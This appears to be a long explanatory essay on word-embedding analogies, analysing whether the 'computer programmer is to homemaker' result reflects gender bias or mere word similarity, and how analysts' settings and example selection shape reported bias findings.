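The unconstrained query is a very demanding test of bias. If it returned "homemaker", that would be strong evidence of bias, because "homemaker" would have to lean towards "woman" far more than "computer programmer" does. When it returns "computer programmer", we learn only that no other word scored higher, which happens with most analogies, including plainly gendered ones.

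The constrained query can't return a word from the question, so it always produces a new word, even if a word from the question would score higher. It can't show that the embedding ranks "homemaker" above "computer programmer" for women, because it never compares the two. It only shows that "homemaker" scored higher than every other word the program was allowed to return. That score is the sum of the word's similarity to "computer programmer" and its lean towards "woman", and the answer alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

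## Does "homemaker" come from gender or from likeness to "computer programmer"?

As derived earlier, the 3CosAdd score of a candidate d is its similarity to the given word plus its lean towards "woman" rather than "man":

score(d) = cos(d, computer programmer) + [cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man)]

The first part is the likeness term and the part in brackets is the gender term. The gender term is a difference, so it is zero for a word equally close to "man" and "woman". Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "nurse" is somewhat close to both words because all three refer to humans, so only the gap between the two similarities suggests bias.

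Bolukbasi and colleagues took "homemaker" as a sign of sexism, attributing the answer mainly to the gender term. Zhang and colleagues reply that the answer comes from likeness to "computer programmer" and that the analogy "is not due to gender bias", although they don't claim that embeddings are free of bias. One could test this by running the query without the gender term, and again with "man" and "woman" swapped. If the program answered "homemaker" every time, the answer would not depend on gender.

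### The argument from likeness

"Man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine of 0.77. If their vectors were identical, subtracting one and adding the other would change nothing, and the target would be "computer programmer". Zhang and colleagues prove that the target approaches the given word as the two vectors approach each other. They conclude that the answer will be some word similar to the given word, whatever "man" and "woman" mean. "Homemaker" fits this conclusion, since its cosine with "computer programmer" is 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 for two random words.

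They also ran the query on words that have nothing to do with gender. "Man is to apple as woman is to X" gives "apples". They then took 550 word pairs from the Google test, leaving out the family words, and ran the same query with the first word of each pair in place of "apple". The program returned the second word in 22% of cases overall and in 76% of cases for plurals. The step from "man" to "woman" can therefore lead from a singular to its plural, which would be unlikely if that step carried only gender. The words in these pairs are very similar to each other, with a mean cosine of 0.62.

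Consistent with this account, Nissim and colleagues found that "man is to doctor as dog is to X" gives "veterinarian", even when the program is allowed to repeat "doctor". Replacing "man" with "woman" gives the same answer. "Man" and "dog" are presumably much less alike than "man" and "woman", so the offset from "man" to "dog" is long enough to move the target away from "doctor".

But a proof about limits doesn't show how similar "man" and "woman" must be for likeness to outweigh gender. The offset between them still has a length of 0.68, and a word's gender term could in principle be that large, which is more than the whole likeness term of "homemaker".

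Zhang and colleagues also have to explain why "homemaker" and "computer programmer" are similar. They see no obvious linguistic relationship, point out that neither word is common, and suggest that the similarity is noise. I find this the least convincing part of their argument. Newspapers use both terms to say what somebody does, for example in profiles and obituaries, so the two could well share many neighbouring words. That would explain the similarity without noise, though it is also a guess.

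### How much can a program get right without the offset?

Linzen had asked the same thing about analogies in general. He ran the Google test with cruder rules that ignore part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of the given word b. Another ignores a and returns the word most similar to b and c together. (Linzen writes the questions in the swapped form described earlier.) All of these rules exclude the input words from the possible answers.

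Returning the singular word's nearest neighbour gave the right plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which moves in the wrong direction, still gave the right plural 45% of the time. This can only work because few other words are as similar to "banana" as "bananas" is.

Plurals were the most extreme category. Across the whole test, 3CosAdd beat the cruder rules by a wide margin. Linzen used three embeddings that differ in how many neighbouring words the program reads on each side during training, and his figures imply these accuracies:

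| words read on each side | 3CosAdd | ignoring a | nearest neighbour of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| up to 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| up to 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The nearest-neighbour rule gets 24% with the middle embedding, and Zhang and colleagues got 22% by adding woman − man. The embeddings and the selection of pairs differ, so the similarity of the scores may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that on words unrelated to gender, adding woman − man works about as well as adding nothing.

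Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset from "Chicago" to "Illinois" represents a relation between cities and states, it should work in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average when the questions were reversed, and from 69% to 17% for American cities. One reason is that a state has many cities, so the reversed question has no single answer. Across categories, the changes in accuracy also closely tracked changes in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule (a correlation of 0.72). Much of the difference between the two directions therefore depends on which words happen to have close neighbours.

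The same check would be useful for the "homemaker" example. If "homemaker" were the female counterpart of "computer programmer", as "queen" is of "king", then "woman is to homemaker as man is to X" should return "computer programmer". Neither Bolukbasi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report the result.

### What the given word contributes

Fournier and colleagues split the score further. The gender term of d equals the gender term of b plus whatever d adds to it, so

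score(d) = cos(d, b) + (d − b) · (c − a) + b · (c − a)

The first term again measures likeness. The second measures how well the offset from b to d agrees with the offset from a to c, which is what an analogy is meant to capture. The third measures how far the given word lies along the offset from a to c.

Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the correct answers in BATS. The likeness term was large compared with the other two. The agreement between offsets was almost always smaller, but positive in every relation. They conclude that likeness dominates the test, so a program can give the right answer even when the two offsets point in different directions.

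The third term matters for the homemaker example in a different way. It doesn't contain d, so it adds the same amount to every candidate and can't change which one wins. In this query, it is the lean of "computer programmer" towards "woman" or "man". The program could therefore return "homemaker" whether the embedding places "computer programmer" closer to "man" or closer to "woman". (The lean of the given word also has a small effect through the likeness term, but nothing that would settle the matter.)

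Even if the gender term did decide the answer, we would learn only that "homemaker" leans towards "woman", not whether "computer programmer" leans towards "man". The worry about a search engine ranking John's page above Mary's depends on "computer programmer" leaning towards "man", so we have to measure that lean directly.

### Seventh and sixth

The clearest evidence for the power of likeness comes from the extension of 3CosAdd that Bolukbasi and colleagues compared with their pair generator. They took the first 100 pairs from each method that contained no gender-specific words, and printed the first ten on each list that were missing from the other. The extension, which they call the parallelogram approach, gave:

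- petite – diminutive
- seventh inning – eighth inning
- seventh – sixth
- east – west
- tripled – doubled
- breast cancer – cancer
- meter hurdles – meter dash
- thousands – tens
- eight – seven
- unemployment rate – jobless rate

Only "breast cancer", and perhaps "petite", has an obvious link with women.

The formula shows why. The approach looks for the pair with the smallest squared mismatch between its offset and she − he, which expands to

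|she − he|² + |x − y|² − 2 (she − he) · (x − y)

The first part is about 0.78 for every pair. For two near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.9 whose offset has nothing to do with gender, the second part is 0.2 and the third is zero, so the mismatch is 0.98. For two words with a cosine of 0.5 whose offset has a cosine of 0.4 with she − he, the second part is 1 and the third is −0.71, so the mismatch is 1.07, which is larger than for the near-synonyms. To get a smaller mismatch than the near-synonyms, the second pair's offset would need a cosine above 0.45 with she − he, and the offsets of undisputed gender pairs average only about 0.5 with each other.

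The list is a little unfair to 3CosAdd, though. A search over all pairs can pick the closest pairs anywhere in the vocabulary, such as "seventh" and "sixth", whereas a query about "computer programmer" is limited to that phrase's neighbours. Printing only the pairs that the other method missed also makes the two methods look more different than they are.

### A small gender term can still decide the answer

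All this shows that the likeness term is usually larger than the gender term, but the gender term can still affect the answer. If several candidates have nearly the same likeness, a small difference in the gender term is enough to decide between them.

Likeness can make up most of a word's score even when gender decides the answer. In Church's figures, quoted earlier, "queen" has a likeness of 0.65 to "king" and a gender term of 0.15, so likeness makes up about four fifths of its score. But "kings" has a likeness of 0.71 and would beat "queen" on likeness alone. The gender term puts "queen" ahead. Likeness isn't simply a flaw in the method, since a female counterpart of "king" ought to be similar to "king" in other respects.

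The test with apples doesn't rule out that "homemaker" comes from gender. "Apple", "apples" and the names of similar fruits presumably differ little in gender, so the gender term has little effect and the rule returns the word most like "apple". Words for occupations differ much more in gender, so the same rule could return a word other than the most similar one.

For most words, the gender term changes the score by less than 0.1. The standard deviation of gender projections is 0.053, about half that of the cosines between random words.

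Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "homemaker" leans further towards "she" than any other occupation on their list. *Word Bias*, a page of an online course that recomputes such figures for the Google News vectors, gives it a cosine of 0.360 with the offset she − he. The cosine is 0.333 for "nurse", 0.264 for "bookkeeper" and −0.151 for "architect". Multiplying the cosine for "homemaker" by the length of the offset, about 0.88, gives a gender projection of 0.32, which is six times the standard deviation.

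The famous query uses "man" and "woman" instead, and their offset is shorter. If "homemaker" had the same cosine with this offset, its gender term would be about 0.24. This is only an estimate, because base pairs don't always agree. For example, "surgeon" leans towards "he" rather than "she", but towards "woman" rather than "man". If the estimate is roughly right, "homemaker" scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, and a word that leans towards neither gender would need a cosine above 0.74 with "computer programmer" to beat it. Without the gender term, any word with a cosine above 0.50 would beat "homemaker".

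### Would "homemaker" win without the gender term?

Zhang and colleagues don't report which words are nearest to "computer programmer", or what the program returns when "man" and "woman" are swapped. Without these two results, they can't show that gender plays no part. The omission is surprising, because the vectors are public and both queries take a few lines of code. Results that they and others did publish make it unlikely that the program would return "homemaker" based only on its likeness to "computer programmer".

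A cosine of 0.50 is 3.4 standard deviations above the average for random pairs of words, but it is not high for a nearest neighbour. If cosines followed a bell curve, about one word in 2,600 would be at least that similar to "computer programmer", which is more than a thousand entries in a vocabulary of 3 million. The real number could be quite different, since related words cluster together. Likeness alone would explain the answer only if "homemaker" were closer to "computer programmer" than all the other words were.

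The obvious alternatives to "homemaker" are words like "programmer" and the plural "computer programmers". Zhang and colleagues' 550 pairs have a mean cosine of 0.62, so 0.50 is about one standard deviation below the expected value for a word and its plural. If likeness alone decided the answer, "computer programmer" should give its plural or a near-synonym, as "apple" does. It gives "homemaker" instead, as one would expect if the gender term ranked a less similar word above closer ones.

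The next word on the list also suggests that gender plays a part. Celfocus' *Building fairer algorithms* (2022), an article in a company magazine, reports that the second most probable answer is "housewife". The article calls the embedding standard but doesn't identify it, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result. "Housewife" is also so close in meaning to "homemaker" that whatever brings one near "computer programmer" probably brings the other. Still, I'd expect a list ranked by likeness to "computer programmer" to start with words about computers.

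It would also be a strange coincidence if the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer" were the most female of more than 300 occupations. The coincidence is less striking because Bolukbasi and colleagues chose this example for their title and were unlikely to pick a dull one, although they could only choose it because the program returned it.

There is also some evidence that gender doesn't fully explain "homemaker". The pair generator's formula, which gave "schoolteacher" for the same query, doesn't favor closer words once their cosine to "computer programmer" is at least 0.5. So either "schoolteacher" matches the direction from "man" to "woman" better than "homemaker" does, or "homemaker" fell just below the limit. We can't tell which, because the cosine for "homemaker" rounds to 0.50. In the first case, "homemaker" ranks first under 3CosAdd partly because of its likeness to "computer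 programmer".

Most plausibly, likeness to "computer programmer" made "homemaker" one of many possible answers, and gender moved it to the top. Zhang and colleagues are right that the answer doesn't show a special relationship between programming and homemaking, but they go too far in saying that it isn't due to gender.

However, the gender term doesn't necessarily reflect a stereotype. When Nissim and colleagues asked "man is to doctor as woman is to X", the top ten answers included "gynecologist" and "obstetrician". These words are probably closer to "woman" than to "man" because the patients are women, whatever the doctors' gender.

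### Does the same argument work against the pair generator?

Zhang and colleagues extend their criticism to the pair generator. They describe it as listing pairs whose distance |x − y| equals 1, which means a cosine of exactly 0.5. They argue that this cosine and the high similarity of "she" and "he" (0.61) mean that the method simply returns similar words.

But a distance of 1 is only the upper limit. If the generator required a distance of exactly 1, almost no pairs would qualify.

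Correcting this slightly strengthens one part of Zhang and colleagues' argument, since many of the pairs may be even more similar than they suppose, but their conclusion still doesn't hold. Pairs within the limit are ranked by the direction of their offset. By the same rough bell-curve estimate as before, more than 100,000 of the generator's 348 million pairs would be similar enough to qualify, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed the crowd only 150. Similarity can't explain why "nurse" and "surgeon" were among them and "unemployment rate" and "jobless rate" were not.

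The similarity of "she" and "he" matters much less here than in 3CosAdd. The generator compares directions, so the length of she − he cancels out, and the argument about limits no longer applies. At most, the difference between two very similar words may contain proportionally more noise.

The figures in *Word Bias* allow a direct check of five pairs that the generator listed. For vectors of length 1, a pair's score is the difference between the two words' cosines with she − he, divided by the distance between the words. The distance is at most 1, so the score is at least as large as the difference:

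| pair | first word's cosine with she − he | second word's cosine | lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse – surgeon | 0.333 | −0.048 | 0.38 |
| cosmetics – pharmaceuticals | 0.331 | −0.011 | 0.34 |
| sewing – carpentry | 0.302 | −0.028 | 0.33 |
| softball – baseball | 0.260 | −0.066 | 0.33 |
| vocalist – guitarist | 0.140 | −0.041 | 0.18 |

Based on the earlier figures for random offsets, the first four scores are at least 3.6 standard deviations above what chance would give for a single pair. A search through 100,000 pairs will produce a few dozen such scores by chance, which may account for some of the odder entries, like "kinda" and "guy". Chance is a poor explanation for "nurse" and "surgeon", because "nurse" leans strongly towards "she" even before it is paired with another word.

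Likeness still has some influence. The score divides by the distance between two words, so very similar words need only a small difference in gender to score well. Two words with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, so they need less than half the gender difference that words at the distance limit need for the same score. This may have raised the score of "vocalist" and "guitarist". A pair can therefore rank high on the generator's list even if its words differ only slightly, as long as gender makes up a large share of that difference.

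One source suggests that the generator may have produced the homemaker example, which the earlier account attributes to 3CosAdd alone. Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), a blog post that presents the work as "our paper", lists "computer programmer" and "homemaker" among the pairs a program produced, along with "surgeon" and "nurse". It also lists "WTF" and "OMG", although the generator's published vocabulary excluded words with capitals. The post may describe a run with a larger vocabulary, or it may mix examples from both methods. If the generator produced the homemaker pair, the closeness of "man" and "woman" would not explain it.

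## How much do the analyst's choices decide which analogies are found?

The analyst decides which words the program may search, how similar the two words in a pair must be, which question to ask and which answer to report. These choices can change the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to X" from "nurse" to "gynecologist" without any change to the vectors. Nissim and colleagues showed this by running the query through the formula behind the pair generator. They varied the number of entries the program searches, starting from the most frequent, and δ, the greatest distance it allows between "doctor" and the answer.

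### One query under 25 settings

| δ | 10,000 entries | 50,000 entries | 100,000 entries | 500,000 entries | all 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |
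| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 50,000 entries and a δ of 1, and these settings give "midwife". By the distance formula given earlier, a δ of 0.8 admits only words whose cosine with "doctor" is at least 0.68, while a δ of 1.2 lowers that minimum to 0.28.

A single ranking explains all 25 answers, even though they look erratic. The formula scores each word by how well its offset from "doctor" matches the direction from "man" to "woman". Neither setting changes these scores; the settings only exclude some words as possible answers. The table implies this order, from best match to worst: nurse midwife, gynecologist, woman, midwife, nurse, doctors. The program returns the highest-ranked word that the settings allow.

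"Gynecologist" is similar enough to "doctor" to pass every limit in the table, but it is the 51,839th most frequent entry, so a cutoff at 50,000 excludes it. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had kept 52,000 entries, their formula would have returned "gynecologist" instead of "midwife".

More extreme limits give stranger results. With a δ of 1.5 or more, the answer is "she", because almost any word counts as similar enough to "doctor". With a δ of 0.5 or less, and with input words allowed, the answer is "doctor". But "doctor" always scores zero under this formula, so it can come first only if no other word gets a positive score, and this result doesn't show that the embedding is fair.

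"Gynecologist", which is a kind of doctor, fills 11 of the 25 cells, and words for nurses and midwives fill 10, so how biased the embedding looks depends on the cell. The formula searches for words that lie in the female direction from "doctor", so it proves little that almost all the answers have something to do with women.

### Why nobody can tune the settings

A programmer normally picks a setting by trying several values on questions with known answers and keeping the one that gets the most right. Nissim and colleagues point out that this is impossible here, because nobody has a list of correct answers to questions like the one about the doctor. The Google test has correct answers, but it is little help. The generator's formula got only 6% of the test's questions right, or 11% with input words allowed. The formula was designed for another purpose, so these low scores are unsurprising.

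Bolukbasi and colleagues say that a δ of 1 works well, which can only mean that the resulting pairs looked sensible to them. Nothing suggests that they chose the value to get more stereotypes. But a researcher who expects stereotypes may well find "midwife" a more sensible partner for "doctor" than "doctors". The crowd workers saw the list only after the settings were chosen.

One partial remedy is to set δ using undisputed gender pairs and then keep it fixed. "King" and "queen" are 0.84 apart, and "he" and "she" are 0.88 apart, so a limit of 0.9 would admit both pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, that limit gives "nurse". It's still unclear why the words for two occupations should have to be as close together as "king" and "queen".

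There are good reasons to limit the vocabulary. Three million entries form about 4.5 trillion pairs, and the vectors of rare words are less reliable because those words appear in fewer contexts in the training text. Neither is a reason to choose 50,000 in particular, and Bolukbasi and colleagues don't explain the number.

Their filters then removed 47% of those 50,000 entries. The capitals filter removes names like "Mary" and "John", as well as "Doctor", which has a separate vector from "doctor". The punctuation filter removes hyphenated words. The length limit mostly removes phrases, such as "obstetrician gynecologist", though "computer programmer" is just short enough to pass. Most of these removals are harmless. For example, "Doctor" is not a useful answer to a question about doctors. But a rule about typography can also remove a good answer.

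The rule that each word may appear only once on the "she" side also affected which pair the crowd saw. With "she" and "he", the formula scores "nurse" highest as the partner of "doctor", but "nurse" was already paired with "surgeon" on the list, so "doctor" appeared with "midwife" instead.

### Who asks about "woman is to doctor"?

The pair generator at least doesn't require anyone to think of a question. With 3CosAdd, somebody chooses the given word and decides which gender to put next to it. Nissim and colleagues observe that most queries in the literature already imply a bias. People ask "man is to doctor as woman is to X", and seldom "woman is to doctor as man is to X". In an earlier version of their paper, they ran both on the Google News vectors with input words allowed:

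| man is to doctor as woman is to X | woman is to doctor as man is to X |
|---|---|
| doctor | doctor |
| gynecologist | physician |
| nurse | doctors |
| doctors | surgeon |
| physician | dentist |
| pediatrician | cardiologist |
| nurse practitioner | neurologist |
| obstetrician | neurosurgeon |
| ob-gyn | urologist |
| midwife | Doctor |

A researcher who asked only the question on the right would report that woman is to doctor as man is to physician, a result too unremarkable to use in a title.

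Together, the two lists are much better evidence of gender bias than the word "nurse" alone. A word's similarity to "doctor" is the same in both queries, and only the sign of its gender term changes, so any difference between the lists comes from gender. Three of the ten answers on the left are nurses or midwives, compared with none on the right. The query doesn't distinguish the doctors women see from the doctors women become, so some of the differences, as with gynecologists and urologists, may reflect the sex of the patients, but that doesn't explain the results for nurses and neurosurgeons.

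The exact wording of the given word matters too. Nissim and colleagues replaced "computer programmer" with near-synonyms and looked for "homemaker" among the answers, with input words allowed:

| given word | position of "homemaker" |
|---|---|
| computer programmer | 2 |
| programmer | 165 |
| coder | 13,374 |
| developer | 26,117 |
| hacker | 56,646 |

They argue that a real bias in the vectors should also show up with closely related words. "Programmer" is a fair test of this, but they note that "developer" is a weak one because it has other senses, such as someone who builds houses.

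The gender term of "homemaker" doesn't depend on the given word, so only the likeness term changes across the five queries. "Homemaker" must therefore be unusually similar to the phrase "computer programmer", and less similar to other words for the same job. This fits the earlier guess that newspapers use "homemaker" and "computer programmer" in the same kind of sentence. "Programmer" could still be gender-biased, since other words associated with women could be at the top of its list. But the famous answer is about one phrase, and we can't assume it holds for programming in general.

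### "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police"

The clearest example of how much the choice of answers matters concerns race and religion. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues from two groups to several. They used vectors trained on Reddit posts and printed a few analogies to illustrate the bias they wanted to remove. According to Nissim and colleagues, Manzini and colleagues disclosed that they had picked these analogies by hand from the top answers, rather than always taking the first.

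The analogy in the title of Manzini and colleagues' paper, "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", came from a mistake. They meant to compute "black is to criminal as caucasian is to X", but their code computed "caucasian is to criminal as black is to X". "Police" was among the answers, so they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of the title. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with them.

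A reversed query could produce a convincing example because both versions of the query start from "criminal". Words similar to "criminal", like "police", can appear in either list, and a person who looks through the list for a telling example is likely to find one. Finding a stereotype with the correct query is therefore weak evidence of bias, since the reversed query can produce one too.

Manzini and colleagues corrected the direction and gave new examples in a second version of their paper, then changed the examples again in a third. They kept the same title throughout. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from the second version in the opening speech of the association's 2019 conference.

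Nissim and colleagues then tried to reproduce the corrected examples. The paper didn't make clear which formula it had used, so they tried all three and got closest with 3CosAdd. They used Manzini and colleagues' own five sets of vectors, which differ only in the random numbers at the start of training, and allowed input words as answers. The last column gives the average position of the reported answer:

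| version | query | reported answer | average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | caucasian is to lawful as black is to X | criminal | 2.0 |
| second | asian is to yuppie as caucasian is to X | hillbilly | 5.0 |
| second | black is to killer as asian is to X | engineer | 5.2 |
| second | jew is to liberal as christian is to X | conservative | 2.0 |
| second | jew is to journalist as muslim is to X | terrorist | 1.6 |
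| second | muslim is to regressive as christian is to X | conservative | 9.2 |
| third | black is to homeless as caucasian is to X | servicemen | 211.6 |
| third | caucasian is to hillbilly as asian is to X | suburban | 60.6 |
| third | asian is to laborer as black is to X | landowner | 3.0 |
| third | jew is to greedy as muslim is to X | powerless | 8.8 |
| third | christian is to familial as muslim is to X | warzone | 7,172 |
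| third | muslim is to uneducated as christian is to X | intellectually | 16.6 |

The examples in the second version are more convincing than one might expect. "Criminal" comes just behind "lawful", an input word, so it would usually be the first answer under the standard rule. The same is true of "conservative" in the query about "liberal". "Terrorist" has an average rank of 1.6 over five sets of vectors, so it came first in at least two of them, ahead of the input word "journalist". A word has to lean very far towards one group to rank above the given word, as the earlier calculation showed, so this is strong evidence that these vectors associate Muslims with terrorism. The other three answers rank lower in the top ten.

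The third version is worse, with four of its six answers outside the top ten on average. Nissim and colleagues couldn't reasonably reproduce those four with any of the formulas. The averages may exaggerate the problem, since a single bad training run could account for most of the average rank of 7,172 for "warzone". But the top answers to that query were "familial", "domestic", "marital", "bilateral" and "mutual", which would be poor examples of prejudice. Some queries in the third version also start from a slur. If a query already pairs "jew" with "greedy", it is hard to say what an unbiased answer for "muslim" would be.

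None of this refutes the paper's main claims. Manzini and colleagues propose methods for debiasing vectors for several groups at once and for evaluating the result, and they report that the debiased vectors remain useful for standard language tasks. The analogies were illustrations, but they were the part of the paper mentioned in the opening speech.

### What a reader needs to know

Selecting examples can mislead readers even without a mistake or bad intentions. In their main text, Bolukbasi and colleagues show 18 of the 29 pairs they count as stereotyped but only 6 of the 72 that the crowd found appropriate. A reader who saw only these pairs would think that stereotyped pairs outnumber appropriate ones by three to one, when there are fewer than half as many. The paper calls the pairs illustrative and prints the full list with its votes in an appendix, but most people who repeat an analogy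 have only that analogy, not the list.

A long list also lets a researcher choose which answer to report. For "asian is to engineer as black is to X", the Reddit vectors give operator, jockey, technician, welder, stingray, wizard, navigator, provocateur, thief and painter. A researcher could report "thief" as evidence of racism, "welder" as evidence about social class or "wizard" as a compliment. The presence of "stingray" suggests that much of the list is noise. With the Google News vectors, the first three answers are "engineer", "electrical engineer" and "mechanical engineer". Nissim and colleagues therefore ask anyone who reports an answer from further down the list to also print everything above it.

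To judge a reported analogy, a reader needs the formula, the settings, the top ten answers and the same query with the genders exchanged.

Without the formula, it is easy to misread a result. Under 3CosAdd, "brilliant" is only the tenth answer to "she is to lovely as he is to X", after "magnificent", "splendid", "nice" and others. The pair generator probably picks "brilliant" instead because it ranks words by direction alone, so being closer to "lovely" does not raise the rank of "magnificent". In the earlier version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues blamed the distance limit, δ, which they thought had removed words too similar to "lovely". But δ is a maximum distance, so it removes words that are not similar enough.

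The settings include the size of the vocabulary, the filters, δ and whether the program may return an input word. People who use ready-made software may not know that they have chosen any settings. *Word Embedding Bias*, the documentation for the bias-measuring toolkit Responsibly, lists a default δ of 1 for the pair generator, but a vocabulary of 30,000 rather than 50,000. It also warns that the method may force "fake" bias analogies. The toolkit has an option, off by default, to check each pair with an unconstrained query.

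The training settings matter too. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) found that a bias score proposed by Bolukbasi and colleagues often varied more with settings such as vector length than with the choice of text. Rai (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained four kinds of embedding on the English Wikipedia and also found that measured bias changed with vector length, but not uniformly. Both studies measured bias scores rather than analogies, but the analogies come from the same vectors. It would help to repeat a query on several embeddings, as Nissim and colleagues did with the Reddit vectors.

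Ten answers give more evidence than one, but they are still a small sample. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) found that even the word lists in common bias tests are usually too short to strongly support claims of systematic bias. Only the gender group showed noticeable differences at the level of individual words.

The exchanged query is the most useful of the four, because it lets a reader separate likeness from gender. Since only the sign of the gender term changes, half the sum of a candidate's two 3CosAdd scores is its likeness term, and half the difference is its gender term. On the earlier estimates, "homemaker" would score 0.74 for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" and 0.26 with "man" and "woman" exchanged, which gives back a likeness of 0.50 and a gender term of 0.24. (This requires the sums of cosines. If the software prints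 each word's cosine to the target, one first has to multiply by the length of the target, which differs between the two queries.)

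## Do word vectors hold a regular gender relation at all?

If the analogy test is faulty, it can't show that word vectors lack a regular gender relation. Fournier and colleagues complain that critics of word analogies often leave unclear whether they mean that the test is bad or that the vectors don't hold the relation. Linzen, for example, objected to the test, arguing that it mixes up regular offsets with the closeness of related words.

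If word vectors hold a regular gender relation, subtracting a male word's vector from its female counterpart's gives roughly the same result for every pair. Otherwise, the gender term in the earlier calculations would only measure how "woman" happens to differ from "man".

### Ten pairs and one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe an ideal case in which "grandmother" is "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" is "wise" plus "guy", so the offset between "grandmother" and "grandfather" is the same as that between "gal" and "guy". They give three reasons why real offsets differ: different pairs carry different biases, many words have other senses (one can grandfather a regulation or man a station), and the counts from any finite text are partly due to chance.

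To average out these quirks, they took ten pairs: three pairs of pronouns, such as "she" and "he", the names "Mary" and "John", and six pairs of ordinary words, such as "woman" and "man" or "female" and "male". They scaled the ten offsets to length 1 and computed their principal components. The first component is the direction that accounts for the most variation among the offsets, the second accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for most of the variation, and for far more than any other. When they used ten random vectors instead, the shares, averaged over 1,000 draws, fell gradually from one component to the next.

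Zhang and colleagues compared the mean cosine of 0.5 between these ten offsets with 0 for random words. This is largely the same finding in another form, because if ten vectors of length 1 have a mean cosine of 0.5, some direction must account for at least (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of their variation, measured from zero. So the two results shouldn't count as independent evidence.

How strong is a mean cosine of 0.5? A formula from Fournier and colleagues converts it into the average cosine between each offset and the mean direction of all ten:

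√(1/10 + 9/10 × 0.5) = 0.74

Ten unrelated offsets would already reach a cosine of 0.32 with their mean, because each of them contributes to it. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to parallel. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, say that the offsets of related word pairs in general also tend to be closer to right angles than to parallel, but more parallel than they would be by chance.

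There is also evidence that the shared direction relates to gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". From each list they kept the 50 most frequent female and the 50 most frequent male suggestions, then classed a word as female if it was closer to "she" than to "he". This correctly classed 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Using "Mary" and "John" instead gave 75% and 87%, and "female" and "male" gave 84% and 75%. A similar direction appears in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, where the ranking of occupations from "she" to "he" had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from the Google News vectors.

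In the same test, the gender direction detects the female association of "waitress" and "sewing" about equally well, so a word's closeness to "she" along that direction doesn't show whether the word is female by definition or by stereotype.

### A region or a rule?

Random words are a low bar for comparison. Offsets can point the same way merely because all the male words lie in one region of the space and all the female words in another, with no rule that leads from a particular male word to its own counterpart. Here is an invented example with two numbers per word, the second of which separates men from women:

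| | male word | female word |
|---|---|---|
| family | uncle (1, 5) | aunt (3, −5) |
| royalty | king (3, 5) | queen (1, −5) |

The offsets from "uncle" to "aunt" and from "king" to "queen" are (2, −10) and (−2, −10), with a cosine of 0.92, high enough to look like an excellent analogy. If we swap "aunt" and "queen", the offsets from "uncle" to "queen" and from "king" to "aunt" are both (0, −10), with a cosine of 1, so the wrong pairs are more parallel than the right ones. These vectors have a gender direction, but they don't encode that "aunt" is the female counterpart of "uncle".

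Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. The offset concentration score is the mean cosine between all the offsets in a relation. The pairing consistency score compares the true pairs with shuffled ones. They shuffle the second words of the pairs 50 times, leaving no true pair in any shuffle, and calculate the cosines between the offsets each time. The score is the probability that a cosine drawn from the true pairs is higher than one drawn from the shuffled pairs. A score of 1 means that the true pairs' offsets are always more parallel, and 0.5 is chance. The invented example has a high concentration and a pairing consistency of 0.

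They applied both measures to the Google News vectors, using the forty relations of BATS:

| type of relation | concentration, true pairs | concentration, shuffled pairs | pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| inflections, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| derived words, such as "able" and "unable" | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| encyclopedic, such as countries and capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
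| lexicographic, such as synonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The encyclopedic relations keep most of their concentration after shuffling. Countries lie in one region and capitals in another, so even the step from France to Beijing points in roughly the right direction. Fournier and colleagues got an even higher concentration, 0.260, by joining the first words of one encyclopedic relation to the second words of another. Concentration fell to zero only when they drew both words at random. As expected, pairing consistency stayed at 0.5 for all these artificial sets.

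The vectors hold regular relations, strongly for inflections and weakly for encyclopedic relations. Results for other embeddings are similar. GloVe, for example, scores 0.860 for inflections and 0.623 for encyclopedic relations. The standard analogy test would have misled us about the middle of the table, because on it the Google News vectors get more encyclopedic questions right than questions about derived words.

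BATS puts its male–female relation in the encyclopedic group. This grouping can be seen in *„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »*, a translation of the test into six languages by Mickus, Calò and colleagues (2023), which has pairs like "roi" and "reine". Fournier and colleagues report pairing consistency only as an average for each group, so there is no separate figure for male–female pairs. We can learn almost nothing about one relation out of ten from the group's average of 0.559. If the other nine relations were at the chance level of 0.5, male–female pairs could have a perfect score of 1 and the average would still be only 0.55.

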